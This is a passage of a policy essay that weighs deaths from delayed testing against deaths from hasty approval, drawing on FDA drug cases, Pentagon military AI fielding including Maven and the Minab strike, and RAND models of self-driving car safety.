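That figure assumes that doctors knew in the mid-1970s that the drug would save these patients, but the Norwegian trial showing that timolol reduced deaths after a heart attack was not published until April 1981. The FDA approved this use that November. A seven-month delay would have caused about 9,900 deaths if every eligible patient would have taken the drug. But doctors were slow to prescribe beta-blockers. Stephen Gottlieb and colleagues found in 1998 that only 34 percent of some 200,000 older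 American heart attack patients had received one. At that rate, the delay would have caused about 3,400 deaths, a thirtieth of the columnist's figure. He could reply that the FDA had halted beta-blocker approvals over tumors in animals, which may have discouraged earlier trials, so some of the time before 1981 should also count toward t.

### What faster review did

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees for reviewing their drugs, in return for deadlines. The median approval time had been 29 months in 1987 and fell to 17 within two years of the law, according to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review for emergency physicians. The share of new drugs that became available first in the United States rose from 2 or 3 percent in the 1980s to 60 percent in 1998.

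Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that the faster access saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. They estimated that at most 56,000 life-years were lost to drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. This upper limit is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes that the user fees were responsible for every withdrawal and that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody.

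The economists calculated the life-years saved from sales data, not by counting patients. They estimated that earlier access was worth $14 billion to $31 billion to consumers and companies, then converted that amount into life-years. Dividing the dollars by the life-years gives $100,000 per life-year at both ends of the range. If patients paid for a drug that did them no good, this method could still convert part of the payment into life-years saved.

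The losses are just as uncertain, because estimates of the deaths from Vioxx differ widely. Merck sold Vioxx, an arthritis painkiller, from 1999 until 2004, when a trial confirmed that it caused heart attacks. Philipson and colleagues estimated that it caused 1,349 deaths, based on reports to the FDA from people who suspected the drug. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues instead compared patients of a California health plan who took Vioxx with patients who took other painkillers. Scaled up to the whole country, their results implied 88,000 to 140,000 additional heart attacks, 44 percent of them fatal. At 16.2 years lost per death, the figure Philipson and colleagues used, those deaths amount to between 627,000 and 998,000 lost life-years. Even the lower number is twice the highest estimate of the life-years gained from faster review.

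An FDA official objected that these were not real deaths but the output of a mathematical model, though the same is true of the lives saved. A better objection is that a slower FDA might have approved Vioxx anyway, and most of the same deaths would then have followed a little later. If the review had lasted one more year, the FDA would have seen the results of a large trial in 2000 in which patients on Vioxx had more heart attacks than those on an older painkiller. But when the FDA received those results, it took until 2002 to change the label, and it left the drug on the market.

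The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and his colleagues tested the effect of deadlines more directly, by comparing drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before its deadline with all the others. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, 14 percent of the 97 drugs approved near the deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 3 percent of the other 216. If the deadline caused the whole difference, it accounts for about 11 of the drugs with severe safety problems.

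The deadline may not have caused all of the extra safety problems, because reviewers take longer over doubtful drugs, which then pile up near the deadline. Carpenter said that nobody could point to a case where two more months would have mattered. A later study by Nicholas Downing and colleagues found 1.9 times as many safety events among drugs approved near the deadline. But drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many events as the rest, according to HealthDay's *Postmarket safety events for 32 percent of novel therapeutics*. The researchers suggested, in KFF Health News' *Nearly 1 In 3 Recent FDA Drug Approvals Followed By Major Safety*, that some applications contain clearer evidence of safety. Together these findings count against forcing a decision on weak evidence, but they do not show that quick decisions are dangerous in themselves.

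### How much proof to require

Regulators usually accept a drug only if a useless one would have had at most a 2.5 percent chance of doing as well in the trial. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, argue that this limit should depend on the disease. An earlier version by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) sets out the model. It assumes that a drug has an even chance of being effective or useless, and that a useless drug has harmful side effects. The expected cost in health is then

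cost = ½ × (αNc₁ + nc₁) + ½ × (βNc₂ + nγNc₂)

N is the number of patients with the disease, and n is the number in each of the trial's two groups. α is the chance of approving a useless drug, and β is the chance of rejecting an effective one. c₁ is the harm of the side effects per patient, and c₂ is the harm of going without an effective drug. The two terms with n represent the harm of the trial itself, because n patients take a drug that may be useless, and each additional patient delays an effective drug for everyone. In the model, γ, the harm of that delay, is 0.004 percent of the harm of rejecting the drug for good.

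For c₂ the economists use a severity score based on national health data:

c₂ = (deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + people living with the disease)

A score of 1 would mean the disease kills everyone who has it. For c₁, the paper uses the score for the harmful effects of medical treatment in general, which is 0.07.

The trial produces a score that averages zero for a useless drug and m for an effective one, where m grows with the size of the trial. The pass mark with the lowest expected cost is

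pass mark = m/2 − ln(c₂/c₁)/m

If the two errors are equally harmful, the logarithm is zero and the pass mark is halfway between the two averages. The pass mark is lower for deadlier diseases. For pancreatic cancer, m is 2.83 and c₂ is about ten times c₁, so the mark is about 0.6, compared with 1.42 at the halfway point. For prostate cancer, which is usually much less deadly, c₂ is slightly lower than c₁, so the mark is a little above halfway.

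| | Pancreatic cancer | Prostate cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Severity (c₂) | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| Patients in each group | 1,027 | 2,414 |
| Pass mark (usual standard 1.96) | 0.59 | 2.25 |
| Chance of approving a useless drug | 27.9% | 1.2% |
| Chance of rejecting an effective drug | 1.2% | 1.8% |

Suppose 100 effective and 100 useless drugs for pancreatic cancer go through trials of this size. Under the usual standard, about 81 of the effective drugs and two or three of the useless ones would pass. Under the model's standard, 99 effective drugs and 28 useless ones would pass. The 18 additional effective drugs easily outweigh the 25 additional useless ones because the model counts losing an effective drug as ten times worse than approving a useless one. In the 2019 version, the share of useless drugs that would pass ranges from 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and from 1.2 to 1.5 percent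 for prostate cancer.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that half of all candidate drugs work. Montazerhodjat and Lo report that raising this chance to 60 percent would raise the acceptable false-positive rate for pancreatic cancer drugs to 51.2 percent. With a 10 percent chance, their equations give about 4 percent, close to the usual 2.5. Pancreatic cancer drugs have a poor record in late trials, so the case for a much looser standard is weaker than the 50 percent assumption suggests.

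The FDA already takes this kind of risk with cancer drugs. Under accelerated approval, it lets a drug onto the market based on an early sign, such as shrinking tumors, and requires a confirming trial afterwards, much as the Pentagon kept testing MRAPs after fielding them. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* covers 133 such approvals with a known outcome. Companies or the FDA withdrew 31 of them, or 23 percent. By comparison, about 22 percent of approved drugs would be useless under the model's rule for pancreatic cancer. When an approval was later confirmed, patients had access to the drug a median of 3.1 years before full approval. The withdrawn approvals lasted a median of 3.8 years.

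### Heart drugs that killed

The model also depends on the trial measuring what matters to patients. In the 1980s doctors gave many heart attack survivors encainide or flecainide, which suppress extra heartbeats. Survivors with many extra beats were more likely to die suddenly, so doctors assumed that suppressing the beats would save lives. The FDA approved both drugs for rhythm disorders without evidence that they reduced deaths.

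The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, enrolled heart attack survivors whose extra heartbeats had already responded to antiarrhythmic drugs and randomly assigned them to keep taking a drug or to take a placebo. Some cardiologists thought it unethical to deny anyone the treatment. Results published in the New England Journal of Medicine in 1991 showed that after an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo, or one additional death for every 21 people treated.

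Before the trial, a cost-of-delay calculation would have strongly favored these drugs, because many heart attack survivors were dying and the drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats that doctors could see. But e was negative, so each month of delay saved lives. Changing the pass mark would not have helped while trials measured heartbeats instead of deaths. Beta-blockers and the CAST drugs both seemed promising for similar patients, and trials that measured deaths were needed to show that only the beta-blockers saved lives.

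### A good vaccine made badly

Jonas Salk's polio vaccine had passed such a trial. In 1954 researchers compared about 200,000 vaccinated children with a similar number who received a placebo. Paralytic polio developed in 16 of every 100,000 vaccinated children and 57 of every 100,000 who received the placebo. The US government licensed the vaccine on April 12, 1955, the day the results came out, after a meeting of a few hours. It also dropped the trial's requirement that each manufacturer make 11 batches in a row without live virus.

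Cutter Laboratories, a California company, failed to kill the virus in some batches of its polio vaccine. According to the physician and historian Paul Offit, about 120,000 doses contained live virus. They paralyzed 51 of the children who received them and killed five. The infection also spread to relatives and neighbors, where it paralyzed another 113 people and killed five more. Children who received these doses had a 43 in 100,000 risk of paralysis, almost as high as an unvaccinated child's risk in a whole polio season.

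Checking more batches would have been worth the delay, because it would have taken only weeks, in spring, before most polio cases occur. As with the M16's powder, there had also been a warning. The government scientist Bernice Eddy had found live virus in Cutter's samples in 1954, but her superiors did not act on her finding. Holding back the whole vaccine for another year, however, would have done far more harm than Cutter's batches did. At the trial's rates, about 400,000 good vaccinations would prevent as many cases of paralysis in one season as those batches caused, and millions of children received the vaccine.

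The US government saved time on Covid-19 vaccines without skipping the trials. It paid companies to manufacture doses while the trials were still running, so vaccination could begin within days of authorization. In *Peltzman Revisited*, the economist Casey Mulligan finds that the vaccines' fast approval in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits.

### Review speed in 2025 and 2026

Speeding up the FDA's own review could save much less time now than in the 1980s. The median review time for new drugs approved in 2024 was 11.7 months and had been rising slowly, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA's Median Review Time Remains Less Than One Year*. At the end of September 2025, the FDA was meeting eight of its ten review goals for that year's applications, compared with all ten a year earlier. Many applications were still pending at both dates, so this is weak evidence of a slowdown.

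In June 2025 the agency announced a voucher program that promises selected companies a decision in one to two months instead of ten to twelve. In January 2026 it published draft guidance on trials of drugs and vaccines that use Bayesian statistics, which combine new results with earlier evidence. It had issued similar guidance for medical devices in 2010, as *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026) notes. If the earlier evidence is good, these trials can be smaller and finish sooner. This could matter more than the vouchers, because trials take years and the review takes months. Campaigners still want more speed, including the Taxpayers Protection Alliance in *Blocking Breakthroughs* (2026).

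It is too early to know how many deaths these changes will prevent or cause. In Downing's study, the first safety event came a median of 4.2 years after approval, so many of the problems with drugs approved under the vouchers would not appear until about 2030.

### Whether the two kinds of death count alike

All of these calculations give a death from delay the same weight as a death from a bad drug. A regulator who disagrees can give deaths from bad drugs a weight of w and insist on testing whenever w × S exceeds L. With Philipson and colleagues' figures, faster review is a mistake only if w exceeds 2.5 using the low estimate of its benefits, or 5.5 using the high estimate.

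One reason to choose a w above 1 is that most people think it worse to kill someone than to fail to save them. But this distinction does not fit drug approval well. A regulator who holds back a drug does more than fail to save patients, because the regulator uses the law to stop them from buying a drug that a company is willing to sell them. Approval only permits the drug's use, while the company makes it and a doctor prescribes it. The distinction is clearest when the state hands out the product, as an army does with a rifle.

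People also care more about victims they can name than about statistical ones, and with his graveyard metaphor, Tabarrok assumes that the victims of bad drugs are the visible ones. The victims of thalidomide and the Cutter vaccine were visible, but the patients killed by Vioxx or the drugs tested in CAST looked like ordinary heart patients, and only a comparison of groups revealed the harm. Victims of delay can be visible too, as AIDS patients were when they protested outside the FDA in 1988. Visibility may explain how officials behave, but it is a poor reason to weigh the deaths differently, since a life is worth the same whether or not anyone can identify the victim.

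Consent is a better reason, and it supports a lower w for severe illness in informed adults and a higher one for products that healthy people take or that can harm bystanders. Someone dying of pancreatic cancer may sensibly accept a drug that has a one-in-four chance of being useless, and a regulator who refuses it overrules the person who bears the risk. A healthy child cannot agree to a vaccine, and most of the people paralyzed by Cutter's virus had never taken the vaccine. But consent requires information. The heart patients of the 1980s agreed to take drugs that their doctors believed would protect them, and without a trial neither group could have known otherwise.

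Officials have personal reasons to prefer delay. The US health secretary and the director of the National Institutes of Health both left their posts within months of the Cutter disaster, while no official is known to have lost a job over the delay in approving beta-blockers. Tabarrok concludes that the FDA is too cautious. But we can't judge how cautious the agency is in practice from this incentive alone, because companies, patients and Congress press for faster approval. Carpenter's results suggest that this pressure can also lead to false approvals.

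A false approval can also harm people who never took the product, if it leads them to refuse good ones. Any resulting deaths belong in S, so including them does not require a higher w. These deaths are hard to estimate, and the loss of trust does not always last. Reported polio cases in the United States fell from about 29,000 in 1955 to about 5,500 in 1957, so the Cutter incident did not stop vaccination from working. A long hold can also reduce trust, especially among patients who watch others die while they wait.

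The best argument for equal weight is that people do not know in advance which kind of victim they might become. Someone who could fall ill with anything, and might take any drug, would want the policy that gives the lowest overall chance of dying, whether from a bad drug or from the lack of a good one. If regulators set w at 2, they would accept up to two deaths from delay to prevent one from a bad drug, and they would need to justify the additional death.

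Defenders of caution can accept all of this and still ask for more proof, because a mistaken hold is easier to correct than a mistaken approval. While a drug is on hold, its maker has a strong incentive to run the trial that would release it. Once doctors believe a drug saves lives, the maker has little to gain from another trial, and patients may refuse to risk getting the placebo. CAST tested drugs that the FDA had already approved. Many doctors considered the trial unnecessary, and it went ahead only because the US government paid for it.

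## The Pentagon's case for fielding AI quickly

Drug trials and approval records give regulators some numbers on deaths from delay and from haste. Hegseth made the same comparison for military AI without such numbers. In the AI strategy he signed for the Department of War (2026) on January 9, he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." In AI research, alignment means that a system does what its designers and users intend. Hegseth didn't define the word, and he may have meant agreement among Pentagon offices. If he meant it in the AI research sense, he was claiming that L exceeds S for military AI in general.

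Hegseth ordered seven "pace-setting" projects, including one to build AI agents that help commanders with everything from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. The Pentagon's digital and AI office must measure how quickly each project deploys its software and report the results every month. Troops should get new commercial AI models within 30 days of public release. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the barriers, along with contracting and hiring. In a speech at SpaceX that month, he said such barriers "are now treated as operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences" (Lopez, in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*).

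The memo contains no evidence that delay causes deaths. Hegseth gave no casualty figures and no estimate of how long the tests take. He argued that military AI is a race, that commercial models are improving quickly and that the United States must keep its lead. A strategy memo may be the wrong place for such estimates, and its classified annexes could contain some. But Gates could cite a monthly death toll and a vehicle with a combat record when he asked for speed and later for partial solutions.

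Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the strategy measures success by the rate of adoption instead of reliability or performance. That is a little unfair, because Hegseth also asked for measures of "mission impact" and for user feedback within days, which amounts to concurrent testing. But users can report only the faults they notice. Heavy use of a targeting aid shows that officers like it, but they may like it just as much if it is often wrong.

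### Cutting the test office

Hegseth had already shrunk the office that oversees operational testing across the armed services. Congress created the office in 1983, partly because of the M16's failures in Vietnam, according to an August 2026 letter from members of Congress to Hegseth, posted by Senator Warren's office (2026).

In a May 2025 Department of Defense memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, Hegseth limited the testing office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and gave officials seven days to end its contractor support. He said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that hampered the department's ability to deploy the best systems quickly. He expected the changes to save more than $300 million a year. In August 2026, members of Congress were still asking for the analysis behind the decision.

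Counts of the earlier staff differ. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives 126 authorized civilian positions, while the positions in a table from GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89. According to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), 82 civilians actually worked there. Authorized positions fell to 30 in June 2025 and rose to 45 by January 2026.

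The office also cut the number of weapons programs it oversees from 265 to 173. Some of the dropped programs had finished testing or been canceled. It now has 45 positions, or 3.8 programs per position, compared with 2.1 or 3.0 before, depending on which count of its earlier positions is right. Staff told GAO that they had to take on programs outside their expertise, which raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls. GAO did not identify a case where this had happened.

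In the formula, these cuts lower p, the chance that testers find a fault and someone fixes it. It is doubtful that they also reduce t, because nobody has shown that the office was holding programs up. In July 2026 GAO put the average time to deliver a major capability at more than 12 years, longer than the year before (Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026)). One year is too short to judge the cuts by that average. MeriTalk reported that GAO attributed delays in the rapid programs to immature technology and staff shortages. In December 2025 GAO had recommended that programs involve testers earlier and test repeatedly to deliver faster, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025). If GAO is right, losing testers could lengthen the delay.

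Rapid programs get the least scrutiny. These programs fall outside the office's formal mandate, and in February 2026 it was overseeing only 15 of about 110 rapid programs. Outsiders can also see less than before, because the Pentagon had removed the office's unclassified annual reports from its website by the end of July.

### Assurance in the contract

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, calls for both speed and safeguards. In it, he told national security agencies to make the most advanced models available "without delay" and to ensure that their AI is reliable, holds up outside the conditions its designers intended, and stays under human control. Officials had 120 days to submit standard testing methods and 90 days to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The existing version, the Department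 of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets guidelines for minimizing the probability and consequences of failures.

Vinh Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, writes that the new approach "makes assurance a term of the contract" (Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*). Trump describes only one kind of clause, a narrower one that would stop a company from disabling or materially changing a system without the government's approval. The clause followed a dispute in which the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model for lethal autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the other assurance requirements to reach contracts as well (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026).

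A clause against shutdowns protects troops if a supplier decides to shut off its system, but it doesn't prevent a model from mistaking a school for a barracks. It could also increase H, since a company that discovers a dangerous fault would need official approval before withdrawing or altering the system. A clause that guarantees reliability would be more useful, but only if someone measures reliability. Nguyen himself writes that "a standard is only as good as the means to verify it."

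Experts disagree about how much the memorandum changes. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change in the text. His main doubt is whether people will trust this White House to carry it out.

### Interceptor drones

The case for hurrying is strongest for weapons that protect troops from drones. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. Early in the war an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers in Kuwait, according to CBS News' *Pentagon defends handling of strike that killed 6 soldiers*. In July, after a ceasefire collapsed, at least four more Americans died and nearly 100 were wounded.

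The Army's response included Merops, a system that launches small interceptor drones costing about $15,000 each. The interceptor rams its target or explodes beside it, and uses AI to keep working when the enemy jams its signals. Ukrainian crews had already shot down more than 1,000 Shahed attack drones with Merops, and American troops in Kuwait made their first kill with it in July, according to InternetUA's *США збили "Шахед" дроном-перехоплювачем, який протестували в Україні* (2026). Merops took 142 days to become a program of record, with a permanent place in the Army's plans (Newdick, *Army Explains How Merops Interceptor Drone Became Program Of Record*, 2026).

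Like the MRAP, Merops counters a known threat that is killing people, and it had a combat record abroad before Americans relied on it. But that record lacks the number of attempts. The 1,000 kills could have come from 1,500 launches or from 10,000, so nobody can work out e. The value of d is also much lower than in Iraq. Even a perfect defense that covered everyone would have saved about four lives in July, though a larger war would raise that number quickly.

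The Army sent Merops to the Middle East in March, after the war had begun, so an earlier delivery might have saved some of the first casualties. Blaming testing for that would require evidence that tests, rather than orders or shipping, had delayed the interceptors. In November, Hegseth issued guidance to shorten the approval process for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons, which suggests that paperwork was at least part of the problem (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The MRAP also lost 20 months in the approval process.

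### Targeting software

The calculation is much harder for software that helps choose targets. The best-known example is Maven, a Pentagon program whose algorithms have picked out people and vehicles in drone footage since 2017. The current version combines many sources of intelligence and recommends targets. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* credits it with helping the military review more imagery and strike sooner. Striking sooner can save troops under fire, but there seems to be no public estimate of how many have died for lack of such software, or how many it has saved.

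The available figures measure how accurately Maven identifies objects. In Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, Maven was correct about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad conditions such as poor weather (Air Force Times). The software may have improved since. Comparing it with human analysts is also not always appropriate, because there are too many images for them to review. CSIS cites an executive at the satellite company Maxar, who said that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. Without Maven, nobody would look at most of those images, and software that is right 60 percent of the time is better than no review when the task is to find a missile launcher before it fires.

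A strike can be a mistake even when the AI detects an object correctly. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn* that the attack killed two men and maimed a third, who told NPR they were farm laborers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. If his account is true, Maven detected the vehicle correctly, and the fatal mistake was about who was inside.

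Shabibi also examined US strikes in Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017, and found that civilian harm had increased, with no evidence that the software reduced it. This is weak evidence that Maven caused the increase, because the military has not disclosed which strikes Maven assisted, and the Trump administration had loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia earlier that year. The analysis is still one of the few attempts to measure Maven's effect on civilian harm.

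### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, and Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The US military had classified the building as a naval facility. An analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but recorded this in a tool not connected to the official target database. The imagery used for the strike was seven years old (The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*).

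The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. Officials told Bloomberg that investigators blamed flawed intelligence, old imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a human had made the final decision.

Minab does not clearly meet the rule for cases that count toward S. The military had used Maven for eight years, no public account identifies a skipped test, and a human planner with the same database could have made the same mistake. But testers could have exposed the weakness by planting outdated entries in the database and counting how many the staff caught at wartime speed. Maven suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, or one every minute and a half. If only 1 percent were wrong, the staff would have had to catch about ten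 errors.

Better software might also have prevented the strike. A program that compares each database entry with recent imagery could flag a building listed as naval that now has a playground. Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence (The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026)). Delaying such a tool could lead to civilian deaths, so the cost-of-delay argument would support fielding it soon.

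A fault in an MRAP mainly harmed the troops it was supposed to protect, who also had the most to gain from getting it early. With targeting software, American troops get most of the benefit, while civilians and allied forces bear much of the risk. A calculation that counts only American lives would put the harm in Minab at zero, even though this one error killed as many people as IEDs killed Americans in three months of early 2007. Because the dead in Minab had no say in the decision to rely on Maven, there is also a case for setting w above 1, as with a drug that harms bystanders.

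Civilian harm is becoming harder to count. The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 staff to nine during 2025, and officials told The Intercept (2026) that the remaining staff could not investigate Minab.

### Faults that an enemy can trigger

Fooling software can be cheaper than building a bomb big enough to defeat an MRAP. Matviyuk, of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. An enemy could also try to cause false alarms, for example by making a civilian truck look like a rocket launcher.

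This makes average error rates misleading. Suppose a model misreads one image in 10,000 because of an unusual pattern. A test with 1,000 images has a 90 percent chance of missing the fault. An enemy who discovers the pattern can paint it on every vehicle, and every copy of the model will make the same mistake. The Patriot's operators met their misclassified aircraft by accident, but an enemy would search for such errors deliberately. Testers therefore need to attack the system as well as run it on a sample of ordinary images.

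Hegseth's strategy includes a partial answer, which is to update software faster than an enemy can adapt. An enemy who needs six months to find a weakness gains little if the Pentagon replaces the model every three months. But the new model may share the weakness, and tests of the old model don't show how reliable the new one is.

Frequent updates also change how much harm delay does. Software needs no factory, so it can reach almost everyone at once. Hegseth wants three million personnel to have AI models, which would bring coverage close to 100 percent from the first day. If the software saves lives, delay therefore does more harm than it did with the MRAP. But once troops have one model, the alternative to the newest release is the previous release, and e is only the difference between the two. Testing an update for another month will usually do little harm, while a serious fault in it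 would reach everyone at once.

| | MRAP, 2007 | Merops interceptor, 2026 | Targeting software, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths a month (d) | About 50 | At least 4 in July, from all Iranian attacks | No public estimate |
| Share preventable (e) | 67–80% by early claims | Over 1,000 kills, success rate unknown | No public estimate |
| Limit on coverage (k) | Factory output | Production and trained crews | Almost none |
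| Months added by testing (t) | 0–2 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Main victims of a fault | The crew | The troops it defends | Civilians and allied forces |
| Enemy's way around it | Bigger bombs | Jamming, large salvos | Camouflage, decoys |

### Lives lost by falling behind

Supporters of speed can reply that the table covers only current wars. If China fields better military AI first, Americans could die in large numbers in a future war, and nobody could count those deaths in time to prevent them. An American lead might also deter the war. On this view, the Pentagon has been too cautious. Annett and Giordano report in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, says the department has historically under-deployed AI. Participants in the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* saw rapid fielding as an advantage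 that America's market economy gives it over China.

Invented numbers can illustrate the argument. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year of a major war, and that 10,000 more Americans would die in it if the military lacked a new AI system. The expected loss from not having the system is 100 lives a year, so a two-month delay for testing would mean about 17 more expected deaths. That would be a substantial loss, even though the system saves nobody in peacetime.

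Critics can use the same numbers to argue for testing. A fault that appears only in combat will stay hidden until there is a war, which may be years after the test would have ended. If the system has a 5 percent chance of a fault that wipes out its advantage, and the fault would otherwise go unnoticed for five years, skipping the test means an expected loss of about 25 lives. This is because the fault matters if war comes at any time in those five years, while the delay matters only if war comes during the two months of testing. With these inputs, testing is worthwhile if the chance of such a fault is above about 3 percent. The MRAP designs failed their blast tests far more often than that, even though the technology was mature.

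Supporters have a good answer to this too: the Pentagon can issue the system for training while testers are still working on it. Troops then learn to use it, and they have it if war comes before testing ends. This is sensible for a decision aid in peacetime, and it is close to what the MRAP program did. It works only if the tests continue and someone has the authority to stop the system if the results are bad. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded Maven, does not oppose military AI, but he warned after Trump's June memorandum that "speed without proper test and evaluation is a catastrophe waiting to happen" (Puresource News).

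Some of the Belfer Center's participants also challenged the assumption that being first with the technology brings a military advantage. The Brennan Center argues that weaker rules make it harder to be sure military AI works as promised and doesn't cause excessive harm to civilians. An army that fields an unreliable system can end up worse off than a rival that fields its own version a few months later.

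The Pentagon is still speeding up. It plans to have an Autonomous Warfare Command in initial operation by October 1, 2027. The command would bring the military's scattered drone programs under one headquarters. The near-term milestones reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) cover robotics careers, talks with Congress about new powers and the choice of a commander, but not testing.

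## Self-driving cars and the cost of waiting for safer ones

There is much better data on self-driving cars than on military AI. Crashes kill more than 40,000 people a year in the United States, and Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes its mileage and its crashes. People also openly make the cost-of-delay argument about these cars. In 2016 Mark Rosekind, then the chief US road safety regulator, said the country could not stand by until the cars were perfect, and asked, "How many lives might we be losing if we wait?"

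### The RAND model

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organization, built a model that estimates road deaths year by year with and without self-driving cars (*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, 2017). The user supplies the assumptions, including how much Americans will drive, how quickly self-driving cars will spread, and how safe they will be at first and later. Kalra and Groves did not try to predict any of these.

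RAND's *The Enemy of Good* uses the model to compare, in about 500 scenarios, releasing self-driving cars when they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. Over the first 15 years or so, early release saved more lives in "nearly all conditions," according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives*. Over the long term, waiting led to a similar number of deaths at best and more than half a million additional deaths at worst.

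Two of the scenarios appear in RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017).

| | Early release | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release, compared with human drivers | 10% safer | Nearly perfect |
| Cars are nearly perfect (about 90% safer) | 2035 | 2040 |
| Cars cover 80% of US miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

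Kalra's husband was then president of a company developing autonomous vehicles. RAND disclosed this and said he had no influence on the work.

### Why waiting takes so long in the model

Kalra and Groves assume that the cars improve faster once they are in wide use, because the software learns from the roads and situations it meets. Developers with only small test fleets learn slowly. In the two scenarios above, this slower learning delays nearly perfect cars by five years and means that nobody can buy a self-driving car for 20 years.

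A simplified version of the calculation assumes that 37,000 people a year would otherwise die, that adoption rises in a straight line, and that the early cars improve steadily from 10 to 90 percent safer by 2035. Early release then saves about 780,000 lives by 2070, and waiting saves about 400,000. Both totals are lower than RAND's, which allow for growth in driving, but the ratio is almost the same. Early release saves only about 53,000 of the 780,000 lives in the first 15 years, while the cars are still improving. Most are saved later, because by then the cars have had decades to replace human drivers.

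Waiting does little harm if the wait is short. In the simplified version, if developers could make the cars 90 percent safer by about 2026 without releasing them widely, the two policies would save the same number of lives. People would adopt the safer cars faster, reaching 80 percent of miles in 30 years instead of 40, which would make up for the late start. Kalra and Groves recognized this exception but thought such rapid improvement without wide release "implausible."

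### Proving that a car is 10 percent safer

The main objection to the model is that it treats the cars' safety at release as known. Somebody has to establish that a car is 10 percent safer than a human driver and not 10 percent more dangerous, and Kalra acknowledged that there was no accepted way to do it. The year before, in *Driving to Safety*, she and Paddock had shown how hard it would be by calculating how many miles of test driving were needed.

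The easiest case is a fleet that never kills anyone. The number of miles it needs is

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

where C is the level of confidence required and R is the chance of driving one mile without a death. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a fleet is no worse takes 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years.

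Real cars will sometimes be in fatal crashes, and then the fleet needs

n = λ × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (h − λ)]²

Here h is the human death rate per mile and λ is the cars' true rate. The 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly declaring the cars safer to 5 percent, and the 0.842 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real improvement. Smaller improvements take more miles to detect. Kalra and Paddock calculated most of the results below, and the rest come from their equation.

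| What the fleet has to show | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for injuries |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if nothing goes wrong | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| 20% better | 11 billion | 161 million |
| 10% better | 51 billion | 720 million |
| 5% better | 215 billion | 3.1 billion |

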